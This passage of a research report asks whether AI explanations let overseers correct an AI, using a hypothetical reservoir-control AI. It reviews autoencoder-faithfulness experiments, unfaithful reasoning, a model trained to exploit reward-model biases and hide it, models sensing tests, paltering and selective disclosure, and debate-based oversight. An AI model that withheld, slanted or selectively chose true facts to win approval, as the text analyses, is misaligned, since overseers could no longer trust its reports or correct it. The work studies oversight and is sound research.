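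Suppose the engineers stop the reservoir AI in April because of a software fault and work the gates by hand. The reservoir is nearly full, which is what they want before summer, so they hold the water at that level, just as the AI had planned to. X stays near 5, and soil keeps washing out from under the dam.

To redirect the AI, the people correcting it have to know what was wrong with the plan. An AI that merely obeys will accept any instruction they give it, including the "flood risk" rule that led to more erosion in autumn. The more reliably it obeys, the more the outcome depends on how well they understand the problem.

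### A willing AI without the words

Supporters can reply that a willing AI would do more than obey. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible AI helps people avoid unpleasant surprises, so it would warn the engineers about the erosion in March without being asked. This is a good reply because it addresses the worry that overseers won't think of the right question, and because an AI that wants correction has no motive to leave out anything that would make them refuse.

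But an AI that wants to warn people may still lack words they understand. At the reservoir, it could warn them that the dam will be weaker without needing a word for X.

Suppose instead that the plan changes the valley below the dam in a way that nobody has a concept for, but that the engineers would mind if they understood it. The AI could warn them that they would probably dislike something the plan will do. If they trust the AI, they can veto the plan on that warning alone. But to choose another plan, they would need to know how much of the summer's water to give up to avoid the change, and they can't learn that from the warning.

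The AI also has to work out which of its forecasts to mention. Predicting which of ten thousand forecasts would change an engineer's mind is much harder than predicting that people don't want the AI to lie to them, because it depends on what she already believes and cares about. Even an AI that is willing to help could choose the wrong ones.

An AI that was willing to help would still make the translation easier. It could describe X, ask the engineers to estimate it from last week's weather, see where they went wrong and try another description. In the chess study, researchers had to do the equivalent work themselves by extracting AlphaZero's concepts and choosing the examples.

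The engineers would first need to know that the AI was willing to be corrected. Quick shutdowns in tests can't establish this, just as a record of true answers can't establish that an AI will stay honest. The engineers would therefore need a faithful explanation of why the AI obeys.

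## Whether a faithful explanation leaves its reader with true beliefs

An explanation of why the reservoir AI obeys the engineers could pass one of the tests of faithfulness and still leave them with a false belief. Similarly, a clock that runs exactly an hour fast carries complete information about the time, but people will read the wrong time from it unless they know to subtract the hour.

Researchers disagree about how far readers can trust descriptions of an AI's activations. A natural language autoencoder writes such descriptions and is scored on how well a second program can rebuild the activation from them. The method's developers accept that the descriptions contain many false details, but think careful readers can still learn true things from them. Critics reply that the second program can learn to correct for errors that a human reader would take literally, in which case a good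 score is no reason to believe a description.

### Autoencoders that started from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers changed the guesses that Claude writes for an autoencoder's warm start to test whether false guesses would persist through training on reconstruction. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and followed Anthropic's published recipe with a fifth of the documents.

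Training removed some distortions easily. In one run, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", which echoes the Roman senator Cato. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reconstruction training. A sentence that is always the same takes up limited room in a description without helping to tell one activation from another. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, and by the end of training only 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage.

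Falsehoods that varied with the text survived reconstruction training. In a third run, Claude had to work out what a model would attend to and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The autoencoder that learned from these guesses initially explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for a normal one. Reconstruction training almost closed the gap. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and score each claim against the text.

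| Starting guesses | Variance explained at the end | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Of the second autoencoder's claims, 99.3% were untrue of the text, yet this barely worsened its reconstruction. The normal autoencoder also lost nearly two thirds of its true claims while its reconstruction improved. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes these figures as a sign that training on reconstruction does not remove false claims.

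The researchers suggested two reasons. The reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true words, since Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. They trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each normal guess, which deals with that last word, and it still reached 0.67. The false claims may also depend on the text in a regular way. If Claude reliably mentions Portuguese villages when the text is about a textile workshop, the reconstructor can infer the workshop from the villages.

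Which reason is right matters to an overseer. If a few true words carry the information, the falsehoods are padding, and somebody might learn to remove them. If the falsehoods themselves carry it, they are like the fast clock, and she doesn't know how much to correct for.

The experiment covers one small, dated model and little training data, and another model did the marking. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the input text, however convincing it looked. They avoided calling the other claims false, because a claim that is wrong about the text can still be right about the computation. For example, if a model misread "Peru" as "Portugal", a claim that it was representing Portugal would be correct.

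### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar check on their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. About 64% of the autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Given a passage on the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, it named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. These rates are far better than Qwen's, although the Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score (0.61). Different models graded the claims, so the comparison is rough. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, which suggests that the decline in the Qwen experiment isn't inevitable.

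Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several points in the text. When they compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of each passage, recurring claims were more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time, and on average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

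This is sensible advice for someone looking for leads. At the reservoir, a description with the theme "damage to the dam" would be a good reason to inspect the dam, even with a one-in-three chance of being wrong. But to choose a repair, the engineers would need details such as where the damage is and what causes it.

The strongest evidence for the descriptions concerns the model's state, which is what an overseer wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at fifty random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. When they rewrote test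 questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same.

Their auditing experiment also depended on a behavior the model had learned to hide. Marks and colleagues had built the model for an earlier study by training it on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score AI answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. In a typical success, the AI auditor got it to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions then referred to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented paper, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the model already trained on the documents about it.

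In that experiment the auditor could question the model further, so a false lead only wasted its time. The engineers would not have that protection if they read one description on Thursday and had to set the gates on Friday. The descriptions also revealed the hidden motive only when the autoencoder read the right layer of the network. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular biases, but not that they were biases of reward models.

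### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld objected that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï tested a version of this objection in an experiment. In training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one description, and nothing requires the description to rule out a false alternative. An overseer needs a description that does, because she may have to decide whether the AI's activation represents a risk of flooding or of seepage when both accounts sound reasonable.

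Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for the overseer and scored each account c of an activation h by

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

where AR(c) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from c, and the cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction. This favours the autoencoder, because the score uses the real activation, which no human reader could compare with the description.

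The autoencoder's own account of a conversation beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model write versions of the account with a single claim changed, such as by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of what the user wanted. The original beat these versions only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

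A false word has little effect on the score because it hardly changes the distance between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The two were already about 22 degrees apart, and changing one word moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Rival explanations with one false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised rewording more than it penalised a false claim.

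This test could make the autoencoder look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. If many of the description's claims are false, as in the summer experiment on the same base model, then some comparisons are between two false claims, and neither deserves the higher score. That would partly explain the poor scores, but people reading the descriptions would still be given false claims.

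All these rivals were also false about the conversation, which an overseer could read for herself. Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the conversation from claims about what the activation encodes, and from claims about the whole computation, including what the model plans. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, and explicitly leaves aside how the model then uses that activation. At the reservoir, "X is at 5 and has been for three weeks" could pass this stricter check, and the engineers still wouldn't know from it whether X affects the gates.

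### Reducing inventions and measuring confidence

If false claims survive because the training goal doesn't penalise them, a different goal might remove them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. They point out that two descriptions can differ in what they imply and still earn the same reward. One might imply that X is 3 or 7 with equal probability, and another that X is 5 three times in four and otherwise 1 or 9 with equal probability. In both cases the best single guess is 5 and the average squared error is 4, so training on single guesses rewards them equally. Training that took account of the whole range of possible activations kept the gain in usefulness on three families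 of models and slowed the growth of invented details.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims, partly by changing how they train and apply autoencoders. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead built a system that reconstructs the original text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions using only that reconstruction. They rewarded reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. The system beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail, and when reading clinical summaries it invented patients' names far less often. Its reconstructions also became repetitive, and in one of the best versions over a third consisted largely of repeated phrases. A bigger limitation for oversight is that the overseer usually has the original text already and wants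 to know how the AI interpreted it.

An explanation that is sometimes false would do less harm if it came with a reliable warning. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether oracles can provide one. They reused the secret-word task from *Activation Oracles* and, for each method, collected 6,000 answers from each of four oracles. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

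Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" to almost every question and was right 22% of the time. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In one example where the secret was "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated sampling gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

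Supplying a list of twenty candidate words and scoring each one worked best. On the oracle that kept replying "100", accuracy rose to 59%, so the activations contained information that the oracle's free answers had left out. But nobody can list an alien concept as a candidate. The engineers would have to rely on repeated sampling, which can show that an oracle's answer about X is consistent, but the oracle could answer "flood risk" every time and still be wrong.

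### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

A model can also explain itself, either in the reasoning it writes before an answer or in a justification afterwards. To test whether these explanations name the factors that mattered, researchers often plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they used it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports more mixed results. It finds that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on one.

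Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which leading models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and gave written reasoning that supported each answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models departed from their assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model was assessing safety instead of doing the task, which a reader could not have known without seeing the original instruction.

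The best positive evidence comes from prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two facts about the patient. Other models predicted the new answer, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. If A is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

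A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.3, because the explanation would have removed three tenths of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations helped.

The explanations also misled every predictor in 5–15% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car go straight on again.

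An explanation can be helpful even if it contains little self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, about nine tenths of the benefit remained. Most of the help therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model supplied it. The loss of the other tenth appeared in all five families, and it is the best sign in the study that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

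Those predictors were all models, and people may not benefit as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

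This study is the most direct evidence on how explanations affect people's beliefs, and it suggests that explanations can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate. But the study is small, and GPT-4 is an old model. The explanations came in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from taking a second look. An AI judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from AI readers are a poor guide to how people will do.

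Training can make models' accounts more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o chose on behalf of various characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Researchers calculated from its choices how much weight it gave to each attribute, and asked it to report the weights. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.46, and rose to 0.71 after the model was trained to report its weights for other decisions. This kind of training works only for attributes that people can name and measure, such as rainfall, so it wouldn't help with X.

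### An experiment with a known cause

Of the three tests of faithfulness, counterfactual prediction is the most relevant to correction, because anyone who corrects an AI relies on a prediction of what it will do after the change. It also measures the reader's beliefs, so a false detail counts against an explanation only if it leads her to a wrong prediction. Reconstruction is a much poorer guide, since an autoencoder can pass that test even when almost every claim in its explanation is false. The intervention test is still necessary for repairs, because a person who wants to change the AI's goals has to predict the effect of changing something inside it.

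To settle this, researchers would need an AI whose internal state they already knew. Denamganaï suggests creating the state deliberately, for example by adding a direction to the activations while leaving the conversation unchanged, and then confirming independently that it took hold. Researchers could do this with a simulated dam controller and three groups of engineers. One group would get only the controller's inputs and outputs. Another would also get descriptions from a normal autoencoder, and the third would get descriptions from an autoencoder that started with false guesses and had the same reconstruction score. All the engineers would predict the controller's behaviour in new weather, choose one of several repairs, and state their confidence. The researchers would then carry out the repairs.

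If the two groups with descriptions chose the right repair equally often, and more often than the group without descriptions, the false claims would be harmless. If the false-start group did worse, a description could score well on reconstruction and still be unsafe to act on. The second result seems more likely, because human readers have not been trained to undo the errors. Some of the planted states should be quantities like X that the engineers have no word for, since the experiments so far used secret words, hints and attributes that people could already name.

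## Whether accurate but selective explanations mislead overseers

Even if every claim in the reservoir AI's explanations were true, the AI would still choose which claims to include. A selective explanation consists of true statements whose choice, order or wording favours one conclusion.

### Three good results out of ten

In an invented example, the AI has run ten tests of a new plan for the reservoir. Each test comes out well with probability 0.8 if the plan is safe and 0.5 if it isn't. Before seeing any results, the engineers think the plan is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Five tests came out well and five badly, and the AI shows the engineers three of the good results.

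A good result multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An engineer who takes the three results for a random sample calculates

1.6³ ≈ 4.1, which is odds of about 4 to 1, or 80%.

A second engineer knows that the AI shows three good results whenever it has them. All she learns is that at least three of the ten tests came out well. That happens 99.99% of the time with a safe plan and 94.5% of the time with an unsafe one, so her estimate is

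0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9453) ≈ 51%.

A third engineer sees all ten results:

1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.107, which is odds of about 1 to 9, or 10%.

The AI has misled the first engineer without telling her anything false. The second engineer isn't misled, but she has learned almost nothing, because she would have seen the same three results if all ten tests had come out well. In that case, the full record would have put the plan's safety at 99%. Her scepticism protects her from false confidence, but it can't meet the standard D(H + E) = D(H + M), because she gets the same explanation for a plan she should approve and one she should veto.

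### When scepticism forces disclosure

In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom argued that a sceptical audience can make a sender disclose everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies this argument to companies. The company with the best news announces it, so investors conclude that a silent company doesn't have the best news. The company with the second-best news then gains by announcing too, and so on.

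The same could happen at the reservoir if the engineers knew that there were ten tests, let the AI show any number of the results, and counted every missing result as bad. If the AI showed only three good results, they would put the chance of safety below 1%. Showing all five good results would raise this to 10%, so the AI would show all five, and the engineers would know the whole record. The second engineer learned so little because the AI always stopped at three, however many good results it had.

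The argument depends on the audience knowing what the sender could have disclosed. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that they could safely publish. One of his answers is that a silent manager may have no forecast. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) makes the same point. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or has bad news, so some managers can hide bad news by staying silent.

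Suppose the engineers think the AI is equally likely to have run three tests or ten. Three good results are strong evidence if it ran three and almost none if it ran ten. Averaging the two cases gives

0.756 / (0.756 + 0.535) ≈ 59%,

which is still far above the 10% that the full record supports.

A sender can also leave out data without looking suspicious. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a reader who can't check how much data the sender saw or whether it left any out. The sender does about as well as it can by exaggerating somewhat and showing data that look the way honest data would if the exaggeration were true. At the reservoir, the AI could show four good results and one bad one, the mix a safe plan should produce, so engineers wary of a perfect record would see nothing odd.

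These economists wrote about companies and investors, and applying their argument to alien concepts is this report's inference. Suppose an AI reports good forecasts about some danger but withholds bad ones, and good and bad outcomes are equally likely. If the engineers believe there is a 90% chance that the AI has a forecast, its silence implies a 91% chance that the outcome will be bad. If they believe there is only a 20% chance that it has one, the figure is 56%. If the danger has never occurred to them, they don't notice the silence. A general rule of treating silence about unknown matters as bad news would count equally against every plan, because the AI is silent about thousands of things under each one.

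### How sceptical people are

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested people's scepticism with 414 students who played a game in pairs. One player, the sender, knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some lettered balls drawn from it. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender showed some of the drawn balls to the other player, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders couldn't fake a ball, and they earned more when the guess was higher, whatever the urn's true colour.

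Most senders showed their best balls. The readers knew how many balls the sender had to choose from and grew more suspicious as that number rose, but not suspicious enough. When senders picked three balls from fifty instead of showing all three they had, the best guess for a set of equal quality fell by 43 points out of 100, but the readers' guesses fell by only 28. Their guesses were also much less informative when senders had fifty balls. The correlation between the guess and the true colour was then 0.15, compared with 0.59 for three balls and 0.62 for ten.

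An AI that can choose among thousands of true facts is more like the sender with fifty balls. The students also had two advantages the engineers would lack. They knew how many balls there were, and after each of thirty rounds they saw everything the sender could have shown.

People also seem slow to ask about a subject that an explanation skips. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected readers to be more suspicious about an omitted attribute, particularly when the other was disclosed, but the readers weren't. An engineer who has read a frank account of the flood risk may therefore not think to ask about the foundation.

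Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and *Artful paltering* (Rogers and colleagues, 2017) showed that people do it strategically. AI systems can also palter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model argued for the theory and was allowed to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points, although nearly all of the theories were false.

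The model didn't follow its instructions perfectly. An AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of its main claims as false, and those claims may account for some of the rise in belief. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth of individual claims may be a weak guide to the truth of the conclusion they support.

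The accuracy rule still removed more than half of the effect, partly because in 15% of the conversations the model didn't follow its instruction to argue for the conspiracy. When the model argued against the theories under the same rule, it lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as without the rule. The ban on false statements therefore favored true conclusions, though it didn't stop people from drawing false ones.

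### What an AI learns from approval

In that experiment the researchers told the model which side to take. An AI could also learn, from the way people reward it, to select facts. Saunders pointed out that an AI that earns points for the overseer's approval of its action, and further points for an informative explanation, would tend to withhold any explanation that lowered her approval.

Suppose the engineers would give the spring plan 8 points if they didn't know about the erosion and 2 if they did, and would add 3 points for a good explanation. The AI gets 2 + 3 = 5 points if it explains the erosion and 8 if it keeps quiet. Raising the bonus to 7 would give the AI 9 points for explaining the erosion, but it would also reward the AI for proposing harmful plans that are interesting to explain.

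Saunders's remedy is to have the engineers score the plan before they read its explanation, using everything they have learned from earlier explanations. They give points for an explanation only if they learn something new from it. The first time the AI proposes the spring plan, it gets 8 points for the plan and 3 for explaining the erosion. The second time, the engineers already know about the erosion, so the AI gets 2 points for the plan and none for the explanation. Each proposal is a separate training episode, so the AI has no reason to withhold an explanation now to protect a later score. Only the scoring has to come first, so the engineers can still veto the plan after they read the explanation.

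For this to work, the explanation has to apply to more than one plan. "This plan will wear away the foundation" exposes only the spring plan, and the AI could earn another 8 points with a slightly different schedule. "Holding X between 4 and 6 for weeks wears away the foundation" would expose all such schedules, if the engineers could recognise X.

Saunders names three weaknesses in the scheme. Training becomes harder because the AI earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. The AI may also be able to deceive before it can explain the deception well, and nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. Finally, the scheme fails for any deceptive action that the AI can't explain in a general way. An action that depends on an alien concept could easily be one of these.

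There is some evidence that rewards for approval encourage paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants that had product information customers lacked. After training on user satisfaction feedback, the assistants got far more perfect ratings, but paltering rose by 57.8%. Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression that compared several kinds of misleading talk, the loss in purchase quality associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. After training, the loss associated with unsupported claims was smaller, at 0.53.

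Liang and colleagues tested small models that are now old, and they used an AI judge to identify misleading language. People given the same task agreed with one another only slightly. The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Same facts, different impression

Few tests of AI deception cover paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for false content, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on paltering.

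Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, built a benchmark for this purpose with 160 scenarios from eight fields, such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has a person who must make a decision and six facts, three in favour and three against. A model summarises the facts twice. The first time, it is told only to help the person decide. The second time, it is given an employer's goal, such as getting more families to enrol in an insurance plan, but is not told to mislead.

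Each summary gets five scores. In the table below, i⁺ and i⁻ are the numbers of favourable and adverse facts the summary includes, and t⁺ and t⁻ are the amounts of text about them. The shift is the score of the summary with the goal minus that of the neutral one, averaged over 12 model configurations. A positive shift favours the employer, except in the row for numbers, where it means more figures were left out.

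| What it measures | Score | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | i⁺/3 − i⁻/3 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | (t⁺ − t⁻) / (t⁺ + t⁻) | 0.056 |
| Order | Average over pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact: 1 if the favourable fact comes first, ½ for a tie, 0 if it comes second | 0.106 |
| Numbers | 1 − (figures kept / figures supplied) | 0.016 |
| Wording | Average over mentions of a fact: 1 if the wording helps the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it hurts | 0.202 |

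The models hardly ever left facts out. They included 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. Order and wording shifted most, although the scores are on different scales and can only be compared roughly. All 12 configurations worded the facts significantly more favourably when they had a goal, and 11 significantly changed the order.

One pair of summaries shows what this looks like. The facts about an insurance plan included a yearly limit of $8,900 on what the family would pay, and no cover outside the plan's network except in listed emergencies. The neutral summary gave both facts and warned that costs could be unpredictable. With the goal of raising enrolment, the model wrote "just $8,900" and presented the emergency exception as a safety net. (It also invented a claim about low premiums, which the benchmark doesn't count.)

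JANUS mainly measures texts, so it doesn't show what readers would decide. Giannouris and colleagues did have two people judge 50 pairs without knowing which summary was written with the goal. They picked that summary as giving a rosier impression than the facts warranted in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest scores, compared with 14% on the 25 with the lowest. The benchmark also gives each model its goal, so it can't show how often an AI would slant a summary for reasons of its own.

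The finding that omission is rare needs even more caution, because a short summary has room for six short facts and the models didn't have to leave anything out. The reservoir AI has to choose among thousands of forecasts, so its choice of facts could matter much more than their order.

### Lists of required facts

The engineers could require the AI to report specific facts whether or not they help its case. Requiring only a set number of facts does little. In the urn game, senders who could show up to three of ten balls already filled 95% of the places, so requiring them to show three would have changed almost nothing.

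Demanding more of the evidence can work better. When senders had ten balls, the correlation between the guess and the true colour was 0.26 if they could show one ball and 0.62 if they could show three. When they had fifty, showing three was no better than showing one. The engineers would gain a lot by demanding eight of the ten test results, because the AI has only five good ones and would have to show at least three bad ones. An engineer who took the eight for a random sample would estimate 40%, but one who knew that the AI shows its best results would realise that the two withheld results are bad and estimate 10%.

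The engineers could also name the tests before the AI runs them, and leave a visible blank for any result it doesn't report. They would then know how many results exist, which is necessary for Grossman and Milgrom's argument to apply.

Requiring an AI to include a list of facts still lets it choose how to word them. The slanted summaries in JANUS would nearly always have passed a check that every fact was present. A form with the same questions in a fixed order would remove the AI's choice of order. To control wording, Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact. The shift in wording fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one small model and from 0.234 to 0.087 in another. That is a large improvement from a few lines of text, but it relies on the AI following the instruction.

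The list is also limited to what its writers think to include. They could include the engineers' standing questions about the dam, but not a harm that people have no concept for.

### A critic who knows what is missing

A second AI could look for facts that the first one left out. In the best-known version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

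Economic theory gives some support to the idea that hearing from opposing sides can offset selective evidence, even when the listener is naive. In Froeb and Kobayashi's 1996 model, a jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, yet if both sides produce evidence, it still reaches the decision that all the evidence would support. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows that this result depends on how the two sides share the audience's attention.

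Giving an advocate and a critic equal time can make engineers underestimate the chance of safety. Suppose eight of the ten tests came out well, and each side may show two results. The engineers then see two good results and two bad ones. An engineer who takes these for a random sample would put the chance of safety at 29%, but she would put it at 87% if she saw all ten.

Cao and Sun propose giving each side a fixed set of results and one slot for each result, which stays empty if that side withholds it. If each side gets four good results and one bad one, the advocate shows the good ones and the critic shows the bad one. The engineers see only half of the evidence, but they see good and bad results in the right proportion, and a naive estimate comes to 72%. When there is a lot of evidence and both sides draw on the same kind of data, a reader who averages what she sees gets the right answer.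 If the sides can instead use their empty slots to give more space to their favourite results, they show only the most extreme ones.

Human judges have also done better with debate in experiments. The usual comparison is with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing one adviser. The judges who heard debates started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

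Selective presentation of evidence seems to be part of the reason single advisers do badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Michael and colleagues, which used human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. More capable advisers can make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

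The comparison probably makes debate look better than it is, because an adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is worse than an AI that merely leans towards its own plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing explanations with and without a critic, whose job is closer to checking an answer than to arguing for the opposite one. But its judges were AI models, and people may respond differently. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, although success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

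Critics can also do harm. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which one side may try to show that the other withheld something. Without suitable safeguards, allowing this makes the court's decisions worse. One safeguard for AI critics would be to require them to produce the missing fact. Otherwise, a critic could object to any plan by saying that its explanation leaves something out, since every explanation does.

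### When the missing fact is an alien one

A critic that supplies the missing fact has to put it into words the engineers understand. That is easy if the fact is that five tests went badly. But if the fact is that X will stay near 5 for three months, the critic has the same trouble translating it as the AI it is criticising.

The AI could reply, truthfully, that X has often been near 5 before and that no flood followed. The engineers would then have two true statements about a quantity they don't understand, and might side with whichever AI argued better. The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about this case, because the judges could follow a claim about COVID-19 in ordinary language and the debaters didn't have to teach them a new concept.

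A good critic could avoid the problem by turning the concept into a prediction. It might tell the engineers that if X stays near 5 until April, the water seeping out below the dam will turn cloudy with soil. The engineers could check this without understanding X, and if the critic was right, they would have a reason to listen to its warning about the foundation. This works only if the engineers can observe something before the damage is done.

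An earlier scheme by Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, depends on a similar condition. The overseer sees a random hint about what the AI may be hiding. Most hints are useless, but when one exposes a concealment, the AI receives a penalty, which is larger when such discoveries are rarer. If hiding the erosion gains the AI 6 points and one hint in a thousand would expose it, any penalty above 6,000 points leaves the AI worse off on average for hiding it. One drawback is that the AI would also avoid useful work that might look like cheating. An AI that had to avoid plagiarism might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that it could accidentally repeat one of them.

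The scheme assumes that the pool of possible hints always contains at least one that would expose the concealment. For a plagiarised essay, that hint is the title of the book it was copied from. For the spring plan, it could be "look for cloudy water below the dam". If the engineers could recognise the harm only after a year of learning a new concept, no hint would expose it by Friday, and the AI could hide it without being penalised.

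## Whether people catch errors with explanations when attention is limited

Even if the reservoir AI's explanation were complete and neutrally worded, the engineers might approve the spring plan because they had only until Friday and stopped reading before the part about erosion.

Researchers disagree about whether more explanation helps an overseer whose attention is limited. It gives her more places to notice a mistake, but it may also make the AI look careful, so that she accepts more of its advice, good and bad. Researchers call it overreliance when people agree with an AI that is wrong. More explanation may instead make her suspicious, so that she rejects more good advice as well as more bad advice. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to count separately how often people reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

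### Why this plan and not another

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask for an explanation rarely want every cause of an event. They want a contrastive explanation, which is the reason one thing happened and not another. This suits an overseer with little time because it can leave out everything the two cases have in common.

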